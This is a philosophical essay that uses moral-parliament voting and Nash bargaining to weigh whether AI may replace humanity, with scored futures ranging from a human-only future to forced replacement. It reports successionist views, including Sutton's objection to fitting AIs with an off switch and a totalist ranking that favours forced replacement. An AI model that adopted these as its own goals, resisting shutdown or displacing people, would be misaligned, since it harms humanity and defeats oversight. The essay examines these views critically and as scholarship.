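# Moral parliaments and Nash bargaining on whether AI may replace humanity

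## The question and the idea of letting moral theories decide together

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true. A person can know all the relevant facts about a choice and still not know what to do, because several theories seem plausible and they recommend different things. In the 2000s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed handling such cases by imagining that the theories send delegates to a parliament, then doing whatever the delegates would settle on after bargaining and voting.

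The question for the parliament is whether AI may replace humanity. Moral theories disagree about this more sharply than about most things. Totalism is the view that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, whoever has it. If AIs can have lives worth living, and the same energy can support many more of them than humans, a totalist has reason to welcome a future full of AIs. On person-affecting views, what matters is the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway, so the happiness of minds that nobody has built yet is no reason to build them. Deontology here covers views on which people have rights that nobody may violate merely to bring about more good. On those views, much depends on how the replacement happens. Someone who finds all of these views somewhat believable has no obvious way to answer the question.

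### Who argues for succession

A small group now argues publicly that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about what should come after humans. Its page for the *Joe Carlsmith* episode gives the project's aim as defining and creating a "worthy successor", by which Faggella means an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His guests don't all mean the same thing by the term. Carlsmith works on AI alignment and moral uncertainty, and in the title of his episode the successor is a wiser civilisation powered by AI, which need not exclude humans.

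In the Wall Street Journal in October 2025, David A. Price called people who hold this view the "cheerful apocalyptics". In the passages that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints, Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner at the University of Alberta, compares AIs to children and says no parent would want to fit a child with an off switch. Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, and Sutton replied that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* makes this sound like a conspiracy. Sutton's remarks don't support that much, since accepting an outcome isn't the same as hoping for it.

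Others go further than Sutton. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Ginevra Davis, who calls humans "an intermediary step" and a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do. Elon Musk used the same image in a post on X on 5 October 2026. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post along with a reply from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took it to mean that Musk is ready to replace humans with machines. Marcus may be right, but Musk wrote only one sentence and didn't say what would happen to people.

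Critics call this position AI successionism. The philosopher Émile Torres, a persistent critic, thinks the label is too narrow. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) describes a larger group in Silicon Valley who want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds, and who object to being displaced by separately built AIs. Some of them say that ordinary humans could live alongside the posthumans. Torres doubts this, seeing no reason why posthumans would keep a species that is useless to them and takes up resources. This is a prediction about behaviour, not a moral argument, but it matters for any future in which humans depend on promises made by stronger beings.

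Teslo separates successionists from believers in "handover", who want humans to survive but want AI to direct the future. Teslo reports that successionism is uncommon even in San Francisco, while belief in handover is not uncommon there. Teslo had lived in the city for three weeks and relies mostly on conversations. Handover is contentious. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, publicly rejected it in late November 2026, and Williams (2026) disputes his disavowal in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*.

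According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the idea of AI replacing humanity spreads because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and a story in which replacement is desirable, heroic, or at least inevitable relieves that pain. This may well be right, but it has no bearing on whether totalism is true, so a person with some credence in totalism still has to decide what to do about it.

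### Kira's dinner

The standard tools for deciding under moral uncertainty are easier to see in a smaller case. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She likes them in that order. She may know exactly how the pig and the clams lived and died, and she is still unsure what she ought to eat, because she divides her belief between four views:

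- only human welfare counts (40%);
- the welfare of vertebrates counts too, so pigs matter and clams do not (30%);
- the welfare of all animals counts, clams included (10%);
- eating pork is always wrong, whatever the consequences (20%).

These percentages are her credences, meaning how likely she thinks each moral theory is to be true. The other term she needs is choiceworthiness, a number for how good an option is according to one moral theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), the main book on the subject, explains it as the strength of the reasons for choosing the option. Some theories only rank the options, while others place them on a scale like temperature, where one gap can be twice as large as another but the zero and the size of a degree are arbitrary.

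The simplest rule, "my favourite theory", is to do what is permissible according to the theory you find most likely. For Kira that is the human-only view, so she eats the pork pie, although she is 60% sure eating it is wrong.

The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. This method averages each option's choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by the credence in each theory, and chooses the option with the highest average. MacAskill and colleagues defend a form of this as the default, with exceptions for cases where the average has no clear meaning. Newberry and Ord give no numbers for Kira, so the following table uses invented ones, with each theory's best option set at 0.

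| | Humans only (40%) | Vertebrates (30%) | All animals (10%) | No pork (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 0 | −20 | −20 | −100 | −28 |
| Linguine with clams | −1 | 0 | −20 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Lentil curry | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

Curry wins, though 70% of Kira's credence is in theories on which something else on the menu is better.

### Two complaints

"My favourite theory" ignores how much is at stake. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) give the example of having 51% credence in a theory on which A is slightly better than B, and 49% in a theory on which A is enormously worse. Under the rule, you must choose A. The result also depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord describe someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism but splits that between ten variants at 9% each, and who must therefore follow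 the egoism they hold at 10%. The rule has alarming implications for whether AI may replace humanity. A person with 40% credence in totalism, 35% in deontology and 25% in a person-affecting view would have to do whatever totalism recommends, even getting rid of people by force if that produced the most welfare.

Expected choiceworthiness takes account of stakes, but only if the theories share a scale. In the table, a clam's suffering counts for 20 on the all-animals view, in the same units that measure Kira's mild preference for linguine over curry on the humans-only view. If the figure were 5 instead, linguine would win, at −0.9 against −1.1. Linguine wins only if the figure is below 7, and neither theory determines whether it is. Assigning a number to an absolute ban on pork is even harder. One could rescale each theory's scores to have the same spread, but Newberry and Ord note that this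 has its own difficulties.

The shared scale also allows what philosophers call fanaticism, where a theory that one thinks almost certainly false decides everything because its stakes are so high. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any animal, down to the smallest insect, is as bad as killing a human. If this theory has a credence of 0.1% and each such killing counts for 10,000 of Kira's units, it adds 10 units to the average, while the gap between curry and linguine is 1.3. Totalism can have the same effect on the question about AI, because so many minds might someday exist that a very small credence in totalism could outweigh everything else.

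### From a blog post to a bargaining model

Catholic theologians debated how to act under moral doubt in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but philosophers then mostly left the problem alone until the late twentieth. According to Newberry and Ord, Bostrom first suggested a moral parliament in 2006 and worked on the idea with Toby Ord. He first published it on 1 January 2009, in a few paragraphs on the blog Overcoming Bias (Bostrom 2009, *Moral uncertainty*). Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote.

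Bostrom's example was someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The parliament would mostly vote for selfish living, but the few utilitarian delegates could trade their influence on everything else for the one thing they care about most, so the person might donate part of their income to research on existential risk. A theory's stakes therefore affect how its delegates use their votes, but not how many votes it has. The idea is attractive because it answers the complaint about ignored stakes without leading to fanaticism. Bostrom called it "a kind of metaphor", thought it was not exactly correct, and admitted that it was under-determined.

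Newberry and Ord's report, published twelve years later by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was the first formal statement of the idea. It treats the parliament as a family of methods and recommends proportional chances voting, under which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes after negotiation. In Kira's case, they expect the curry to win because most delegates strongly object to the pie and none strongly objects to the curry. They say this is a judgement about how the negotiation would go, as the example has too little detail for a proof.

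They also think the parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose option A scores 1 on one theory and 0 on another, B scores the reverse, and C scores 0.45 on both. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness on that scale never selects C, however credence is split between the two theories, because A or B always averages at least 0.5. Newberry and Ord find it intuitive that something like C should be available. One reason to doubt this intuition is that a fair coin toss between A and B is worth 0.5 on both theories, so a person who insists on C is choosing something that each of their own theories ranks below the toss.

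Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoided the vagueness by dropping the voting. They treat the theories as parties to a bargain and apply the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result from economics. It picks the option or lottery that maximises the product of each theory's gain over what happens without agreement, with each gain raised to the power of the credence in that theory. Rescaling a theory's scores doesn't change the winner, so nobody has to compare one theory's units with another's. Their 2019 draft tentatively concluded that the approach is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, but the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024, Journal of Moral Philosophy), calls it an open question which is better. Between the two versions, Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) explored a variant in which each theory first receives a share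 of the person's resources in proportion to credence and bargains from there.

### Four futures

Most successionist writing is vague about what happens to humans, and we can't get much of a verdict from any moral theory until we specify that. Four options cover the main possibilities.

- Human-only future: AIs remain tools, nobody creates successors, and humans and their descendants keep everything.
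- Forced replacement: AIs take over, and they or their makers kill or override the people who stand in the way.
- Gradual replacement: nobody kills anyone. Births dwindle over generations until no humans remain, and some people object throughout.
- Shared future: humans keep about 1% of resources, with guarantees that the AIs will leave it to them, and the AIs get the rest.

One per cent of the resources of space is a lot, since one per cent of the stars in the Milky Way alone is a billion or more. The guarantees are the weaker part of that option, and anyone who shares Torres's doubts about coexistence will have little confidence in them.

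The list has no separate entry for some futures that people argue about. One is handover, in which humans survive but AIs control the human share as well as their own. Another is the posthuman route, in which it is unclear whether an uploaded person counts as a survivor or a replacement. These omissions could matter, because what delegates agree on depends on which options they have.

Nobody seems to have published a full run of either the parliament or the bargaining model on this question, so the arithmetic that follows is new. Each theory's scores run from 0 for the worst of the four futures, according to that theory, to 1 for the best. The scores and the credences of 40%, 35% and 25% are illustrative, not measured, and a reader who disagrees with any of them can change it and redo the calculation.

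## What totalism, person-affecting views and deontology say about replacement

Before the delegates can negotiate, each needs a ranking of the four futures and some idea of how large the gaps between them are. Scores between 0 and 1 represent both. If an option scores 0.8 on a theory, a believer in that theory would be indifferent between getting that option for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of the best future and a 20% chance of the worst. Anyone who doubts a score can ask whether a believer would really be indifferent.

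### Totalism and the size of the future

Totalists care about this question mainly because the future could hold so many minds. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support, assuming it contains about 10¹³ stars. Computers powered by one star could perform roughly 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so one star could run 10²⁵ human minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore loses about 10³⁸ lives. If we count only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is 10²³ lives a century, or more than ten trillion a second.

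Bostrom concluded from numbers like these that caution matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying settlement by a few centuries loses a tiny fraction of the total, while a catastrophe that prevents settlement loses all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The simulated minds in this estimate are human, so it gives no reason by itself to prefer AIs. To prefer them, a totalist must also claim that minds designed from scratch would get more welfare from the same resources than people do. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give several reasons to think so. Anyone with the hardware can copy a digital mind almost at once, whereas a human baby takes nine months and then has to grow up. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month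 might sustain ten digital minds for a year, a factor of 120. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year, though faster hardware costs more.

Digital minds might also feel more intense pleasure than humans. A few moments in a fire can end all of an animal's chances to reproduce, while no single meal matters that much, so evolution selected more strongly for extreme pain than for extreme pleasure. A designer of minds would not be bound by that history. Shulman and Bostrom admit that this advantage is more speculative than the others, but the totalist argument needs only one of them to be real. They call a being with such advantages a super-beneficiary. Robert Nozick called it a "utility monster" in 1974 and thought its mere possibility refuted utilitarianism, since utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone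 to it.

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, shows how totalism becomes an argument against keeping any humans. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten AIs, each with 100 times the human's welfare. The same resources would then produce 1,000 times as much welfare. Each replacement of a human with ten such AIs makes the world better, so the best world has no humans left. Hong wants to resist this conclusion, but finds that each replacement also counts as an improvement under two close relatives of totalism, one that values average welfare and one that gives more weight to the welfare of the worse off.

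The shared future costs a totalist little by comparison. Let a unit of resources yield 1 unit of welfare when humans have it and k units when AIs do. The human-only future is then worth 1, an all-AI future k, and the shared future 0.99k + 0.01. Rescaling, so that human-only is 0 and all-AI is 1, gives

(0.99k + 0.01 − 1) / (k − 1) = 0.99(k − 1) / (k − 1) = 0.99.

The k cancels, so the score is 0.99 whether AIs are twice or a million times as efficient as humans. The absolute loss is still large, because one per cent of 10³⁸ lives is 10³⁶ lives, and a totalist counts each of them as a loss.

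These arguments assume that AIs can have welfare. Hong grants this for the sake of argument, but nobody knows whether it is true. A totalist who doubts it may still favor replacement. If the probability that AIs have welfare is q, the all-AI future has an expected value of qk, which exceeds that of the human-only future whenever q is above 1/k. With Hong's factor of 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%, so even a 1% chance is ten times what is needed. However, a totalist would also have to subtract for the possibility that AI lives would be miserable, and that suffering would be on the same scale.

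Alarmingly, totalism ranks forced replacement highest, with a score of 1, because it is fastest and leaves nobody in the way. The deaths do count, as lost years of welfare, but the remaining years of eight billion people are almost nothing beside 10³⁸ lives a century. Gradual replacement ends in the same place later and scores 0.999. The delay explains little of the difference, since a thousand years out of a billion is a millionth. Most of it comes from a guessed one-in-a-thousand chance that people change their minds halfway and keep everything.

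The gap is so narrow that a totalist should reject force if it adds even a small risk of losing everything. A war could destroy both sides or leave the future to AIs that feel nothing. Gradual replacement is better than force if force raises the chance of losing everything by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the shared future is also better if force raises that chance by more than one point.

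Given Bostrom's argument about risk, most real totalists would probably reject force. A score of 1 is based on the assumption that force would certainly work, so it gives the delegate the most extreme position a totalist could hold.

### Shiller's argument for a voluntary end

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the best-known philosophical defence of replacement, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives, but it rules out any use of force. Shiller doesn't rely on totalism. He assumes people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, the capacity for happiness, and the ability to love and write novels. He also assumes it will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could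 satisfy.

He adds the Future Beneficence Principle to these. Under this principle, we ought to make a modest sacrifice when it would make later generations much better off, even if that changes which beings come to exist.

Shiller starts from a principle that most people already accept, that we shouldn't make ourselves a little better off by doing far greater harm to future generations. A generation that keeps warming the climate for its own economic gain also changes who meets whom and who gets born. The people who suffer from the heat would never have existed otherwise, so none of them can claim that a different policy would have made them better off. The generation's choice still seems wrong. Shiller infers that the rule against harming the future must forbid choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one, rather than lowering any particular person's welfare. If so, it is hard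 to see why we would have no reason to choose the better-off population when we can. He adds that nearly every policy with long-run effects does some harm, so if benefits to the future couldn't balance harms, we could hardly do anything.

Shiller argues that human lives are far from optimal, that AIs' lives could come much closer, and that the land and energy that support people could support more AIs. So once people can design such AIs, Shiller concludes, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote those resources to them.

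Shiller adds that nobody may force replacement on living people who don't want it, and that nobody has to commit suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims only that replacement is the good and decent thing for the species to do, and leaves open whether anyone is obliged to go along. People may have a right to reproductive autonomy, and he wouldn't stop anybody from having children.

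This corresponds to the gradual future, but Shiller doesn't pursue one complication. If people keep the right to have children, some will use it, and humanity may never die out. His proposal could easily lead to something like the shared future.

Shiller considers the objection that we should keep humans for the sake of diversity, as we keep gorillas and blue whales. He replies that AIs could be more varied than people are, and that a token number of humans in small communities would be enough anyway. To the objection that struggle and imperfection make lives better, he replies that designers could build in whatever imperfections help, and that humans would be remarkably lucky to have the right amount already. To the suggestion that we should improve humans instead, he replies that starting from scratch is probably easier, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. That reply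 is weaker if people can upload their minds, an option he doesn't discuss.

Shiller accepts that some readers will take the conclusion as proof that a premise is wrong. They could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could know we had done so. He finds this reasonable but precarious, because better science might remove the doubt. They could also insist that humans have irreplaceable value, or that we owe future generations very little, though he calls the latter an extreme view with few adherents.

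Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, defends the value of human beings in particular. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life originating on Earth, and Ord would include any new moral agents that humans bring about. If humanity is a set of abilities, it can continue without people, and Finneron-Burns presents Shiller's conclusion as one version of what follows from that idea. She thinks humanity means human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends if AIs replace us, even if they can do everything we can. She draws on Bernard Williams's point that something may matter to us without mattering from a cosmic point of view.

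This responds to Shiller's conclusion more than to his argument. A definition can't settle which future is better, and he had already compared attachment to one's species with bias in favour of one's sex or race. Finneron-Burns also holds that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. That is hard to accept, because it seems to make a galaxy of flourishing AIs equal in value to an empty one.

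Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, reverse Shiller's priorities. They think humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and they would turn to artificial successors only if something like climate change or an incurable virus were about to drive the species extinct. The successors would then preserve part of a value that would otherwise be lost.

### Person-affecting views and how the end comes

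Jan Narveson gave person-affecting views their slogan, which favours making people happy over making happy people. The slogan applies equally to AIs that nobody has built and human descendants whom nobody has conceived, and Narveson accepted that people have no duty to keep the species going.

Philosophers who write about extinction distinguish the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. For a totalist, being extinct with no successors would be an immense loss even if everybody had chosen it. For a person-affecting theorist, an Earth without people harms no one, so anything bad about extinction must lie in the process. Forced replacement is about as bad as a process can be, and it scores 0. Bostrom estimated that each living person would lose an average of 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. If instead everyone freely decided not to have children and lived out their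 lives in comfort, a strict person-affecting theorist would not object.

Some contractualists reach a similar verdict for different reasons. Contractualists hold, roughly, that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns argued earlier that extinction can be wrong on this test because of the suffering, death and psychological trauma of existing people, but not because of the lost lives of people who never come to exist. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to her and to Johann Frick that contractualism allows giving weight to merely possible people. If they are right, a contractualist could object to voluntary extinction because of the human lives it forgoes. But possible AIs might then have a claim as well, so the reply doesn't obviously help humanity.

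Gradual replacement gets 0.8 because some people would object throughout, and because the last generations would grow old in a shrinking society, knowing that much of what they cared about would end with them. This score implies that gradual replacement is as bad as a one-in-five chance of forced replacement, so someone who thinks childlessness is much less bad than that should raise it. The shared future gets 0.9. People alive today would hardly miss distant galaxies, so most of the deduction is for the risk that the guarantees fail. If failure were as bad as forced replacement and the option had no other drawbacks, 0.9 would correspond to a 10% chance of failure.

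Person-affecting views are divided, though. Hong distinguishes strong views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, from weak ones, on which this is one important consideration among others. Hong illustrates the difference with a case from Derek Parfit. A generation can conserve its resources, which gives both it and later people a welfare of 100, or exploit them, which gives it 110 and a different set of later people 50. On a strong view, exploiting isn't worse, because the people with 50 would otherwise not exist. A weak view lets us say that exploiting is worse overall, but it then also lets us say that a world full of very happy AIs is better overall. Only the strong views block the replacement of humans with AIs, and they do so by making the two worlds incomparable. They give no more reason to create a human than to create an AI.

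Other person-affecting theorists might welcome AI because it could benefit people now alive. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* says that if adding happy people isn't good in itself, the case for creating digital minds depends on whether existing people benefit. Bostrom argued that we should put at least about a 1% chance on technology arriving in time to save current people from old age, and that living for perhaps billions of subjective years could be good enough to make even a small chance very valuable. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age while waiting for the technology. Someone convinced by this might rank the shared future above the human-only one, but only if they also thought AI successors could deliver benefits that AI tools couldn't, since the human-only future still has the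 tools. The illustrative scores assume that successors couldn't, so human-only gets 1.

The ranking can also change once the AIs exist, because their welfare then counts like anyone else's. A delegate who saw no reason to create them would have to side with them in some disputes over resources.

### Deontology when nobody kills anyone

Deontologists object to forced replacement because people have a right not to be killed, and no amount of happiness in other minds overrides that right. The option scores 0, although some deontologists would refuse to score such a violation at all.

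The objection is much harder to assess in the gradual case, because a lot depends on why births decline. If governments limit births, or AIs manipulate people out of wanting children, they violate a right, and the score should fall towards 0. If every couple chooses freely, it's hard to find anyone with a complaint. Some people will mourn the end of the species, but to stop it they would need a right to make other people have children, and hardly anybody believes in that right. The score of 0.7 is a compromise between these cases. It is lower than the person-affecting 0.8 because consent matters more to this delegate, and because the option's description mentions that some people object but not what happens to their objections.

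Some reasons to preserve humanity don't depend on anyone's rights. Finneron-Burns discusses Frick's view that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake. We can respect something with final value by protecting it without wanting more of it, as we protect the Great Sphinx without wanting more sphinxes. Finneron-Burns objects that humanity is more like a forest, because its members die, and keeping a forest requires planting new trees. If so, respecting humanity's value requires making sure that somebody has children, and even a voluntary and painless end to humanity would fail to respect it. Hong points to other philosophers who give broadly non-consequentialist reasons not to replace valuable things with better ones.

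Partiality is a more personal reason to oppose replacement. *why i am not a successionist* describes a preference for one's own kind, and a refusal to sterilise or kill relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) turns partiality into a formula, in which an agent adds up everyone's well-being, weighted by how closely each being is connected to the agent's own identity. Utilitarianism is the special case where every weight is 1. But such a formula protects humans only if the weights favour them enough. If AIs count for a hundredth as much as humans and get 1,000 times as much welfare from the same resources, the formula still favours giving the resources to AIs by ten to one. To stop the totalist argument, partiality has to work as a limit on what we may do, and not only as a weight.

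The deontological delegate rates the shared future highly. According to *Super-beneficiaries*, deontological views are usually insensitive to scale and may give little weight to how other galaxies are used. The score is reduced to 0.95 because the guarantees might fail and because of the objection that the present generation has no right to give away 99% of everything. This deduction is smaller than the person-affecting one because many deontologists care more about the wrongs they commit than about wrongs others commit later, such as the AIs eventually breaking the agreement.

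Deontologists disagree about AIs as well as about humans. Shulman and Bostrom warn that, even if nobody violates any rights, AIs with stronger needs could have stronger claims to aid and resources. They add that, on some views, AIs could have a higher moral status than humans. The human-only future's perfect score also depends on its AI tools not being persons. If they are persons, that future looks like slavery, and a deontologist would have to score it much lower.

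Six of the twelve scores below are the endpoints of the three theories' scales. Of the other six, totalism's 0.99 is calculated and the rest are judgements.

| | Human-only | Shared | Gradual replacement | Forced replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 0 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Person-affecting view | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Deontology | 1 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0 |

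## Proportional chances voting on replacement

With the illustrative credences, Newberry and Ord's parliament of 100 has 40 totalists, 35 deontologists and 25 delegates for the person-affecting view. During the negotiation, the delegates can trade votes on one question for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, and an option with 40 votes has a 40% chance of winning.

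Proportional chances voting gives the same odds as drawing a single ballot from a hat. Voting theorists call that method Random Ballot, or random dictator. Newberry and Ord dislike the second name because the ballot drawn may be for a compromise that the delegates worked out together.

The lottery is meant to make majorities negotiate. If the option with the most votes won, 60 delegates who agreed with one another could ignore the other 40. With a lottery, those 40 votes create a 40% chance of an outcome the majority may hate, so the majority has a reason to offer the minority a compromise.

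Bostrom's original blog post proposed a refinement that Newberry and Ord adopt. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but in fact the option with the most votes wins. This keeps the incentive to compromise without leaving the actual decision to chance. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate what they believe.

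### Two options

Suppose the only options are the human-only future and forced replacement. The totalists vote for forced replacement and everyone else votes against it. The delegates have nothing to negotiate, because there is no third option and no other decision on which to trade votes. The lottery therefore gives forced replacement a 40% chance.

Hardly anyone would accept a two-in-five chance of killing or overriding everyone who objects to being replaced. Heitzig and Simmons (2020) observe in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* that few people would flip a coin to decide which of two newlyweds becomes the household's dictator. Coin flips make more sense for a couple's everyday choices, where the stakes are low and the luck evens out. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) recommends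 such methods only for decisions that are frequent and not momentous. Replacing humanity fails both conditions, since it is momentous and can happen at most once.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a possible defence of randomising. If many people face the same choice and each randomises, the population divides its efforts in about the right proportions. They aren't convinced, and this defence couldn't help here anyway, since there is only one humanity to replace.

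Fairness doesn't justify the lottery either. When people disagree, a lottery can be fair to the losers because they had a chance of winning. But a moral theory such as totalism can't be wronged, even if nobody ever acts on it.

Under the refinement, the human-only future wins by 60 votes to 40. This is a much better result, but it comes from the majority rule that the lottery was supposed to replace. With only two options, the delegates have no compromise to find, so the pretend lottery has no effect. If totalism had 51 seats, the refinement would make forced replacement certain, while a real lottery would at least leave humanity a 49% chance.

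The refinement also ignores how strongly the delegates feel, a complaint also made about "my favourite theory". In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter points out that when there is only one decision, a bare majority with a slight preference outvotes a minority for whom the stakes are vast, and thinks accepting this would be pretty terrible. In the two-option case, the refinement mostly hides this problem because its result happens to be the acceptable one. It avoids forced replacement because 60 is more than 40, and it would do the same if the 60 delegates had only a mild preference.

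### Four options

Adding the shared future and gradual replacement gives the delegates something to negotiate about. If they fail to agree, they vote for their favourites as before. The totalists then expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, and the other two parties expect 0.6 each. If all 100 delegates vote for the shared future instead, the totalists get 0.99, the person-affecting delegates 0.9 and the deontologists 0.95. All three parties gain, so the parliament should handle this kind of case well.

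All three parties would also prefer gradual replacement, which gives them 0.999, 0.8 and 0.7, to the lottery. It seems an unlikely result, though, because in moving to it from the shared future the totalists would gain 0.009 and the deontologists would lose 0.25.

A competing deal that is harder to dismiss splits the vote, with 59 votes for the human-only future and 41 for the shared one. The totalists get 0.41 × 0.99, or about 0.406, which is still slightly more than 0.4, and the others get about 0.96 and 0.98. Tough negotiators in the majority might hold out for a deal like this. The voting procedure has no rule for choosing between the deals, so Newberry and Ord rely on judgement about how the talks would go, as they did with Kira's dinner.

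The refinement makes the split deal worse for the totalists. They accept it for a 41% chance of the shared future, but the option with the most votes is then chosen, so the human-only future wins by 59 votes to 41 and they get nothing.

### Why the deal needs binding promises

Suppose the delegates agree to vote for the shared future. If the totalists break the agreement and vote for forced replacement while everyone else keeps it, their expected score rises from 0.99 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.994. The person-affecting delegates can likewise raise their expected score from 0.9 to 0.925, and the deontologists can raise theirs from 0.95 to about 0.968.

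The table shows each party's expected score for every combination of broken promises. The last column gives the option that would win under the refinement.

| Who breaks the deal | Votes | Totalism | Person-affecting | Deontology | Most votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Shared 100 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Shared |
| Totalists | Forced 40, shared 60 | 0.994 | 0.54 | 0.57 | Shared |
| Person-affecting | Human-only 25, shared 75 | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.963 | Shared |
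| Deontologists | Human-only 35, shared 65 | 0.644 | 0.935 | 0.968 | Shared |
| Person-affecting and deontologists | Human-only 60, shared 40 | 0.396 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Human-only |
| Totalists and person-affecting | Forced 40, human-only 25, shared 35 | 0.747 | 0.565 | 0.583 | Forced |
| Totalists and deontologists | Forced 40, human-only 35, shared 25 | 0.648 | 0.575 | 0.588 | Forced |
| Everybody | Forced 40, human-only 60 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Human-only |

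Each party does better by breaking the deal, whatever the others do. One vote controls one percentage point of probability, so a delegate gains a little by moving it from the shared future to a favourite. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if every party breaks the deal, they end up in the bottom row, where each does worse than in the top row. The risk of betrayal could also stop anyone from signing, since the non-totalists do worse when only the totalists cheat (0.54 and 0.57) than when there is no deal.

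Newberry and Ord say that proportional chances voting gives delegates a strong incentive to find good compromises. Heitzig and colleagues say that under Random Ballot, another name for the same method, voters have no incentive to choose a compromise, even one that is everybody's second choice. Both are right, because delegates have a reason to agree on a compromise, but each can then raise the chance of their own favorite option by voting for it instead.

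Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) encountered a similar problem with software agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They built a small grid world in which two moral theories, utilitarianism and deontology, voted on how an agent should respond to a runaway trolley. The agent could let the trolley hit a group of people, divert it towards two others, or push a large man in front of it. Utilitarianism favoured pushing the man, deontology favoured doing nothing, and diverting the trolley was the compromise. Each theory had a budget of votes, weighted by credence, and learned to spend it selfishly.

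Apart from minor artefacts, the agent never chose the compromise and instead did what the theory with more credence preferred. Compromises appeared occasionally when the voters trained against opponents whose values they didn't know, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the cause. When Ecoffet and Lehman made each theory's votes reflect its real preferences, the agent reliably chose the compromise if the two credences were fairly close. Their voters couldn't negotiate and the largest weighted vote won, so this is only indirect evidence about the moral parliament. It does show that selfish voters can miss an obvious compromise when they aren't bound to it.

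Requiring the delegates to report their scores honestly and choosing the option with the highest weighted total would also work here. The shared future would get 0.954, against 0.845 for gradual replacement, 0.6 for human-only and 0.4 for forced replacement. But this is expected choiceworthiness with every theory's scores scaled to the same range, and the delegates would no longer negotiate.

In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) instead have each voter fill in two ballots, one naming a consensus option and one naming a favourite. If every consensus ballot names the same option, it wins. Otherwise the winner is the option on a randomly drawn favourite ballot. In their example, six people want A, four want B, and all ten like C almost as much as their favourite. The six have no reason to block C, because blocking it would leave them with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance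 of B.

In the replacement case, all 100 delegates would write "shared future" on the consensus ballot. If the totalists refused, they would fall from 0.99 to 0.4, so they have no reason to cheat and the other delegates don't need to trust them. Heitzig and Simmons prove that no group of voters, however large, can gain by abandoning such a consensus together. They also find that voters can get stuck without a consensus, because a single voter can't create one when two others have failed to name the same option.

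A weakness of requiring unanimity in a moral parliament is that a single delegate can block a compromise. Suppose one of the 35 deontological seats went to a view that absolutely forbids creating successors of any kind, so that the human-only future scores 1 and every other future 0. Its delegate would prefer a 60% chance of the human-only future to the certainty of a shared one, and that delegate's refusal alone would bring back the 40% chance of forced replacement.

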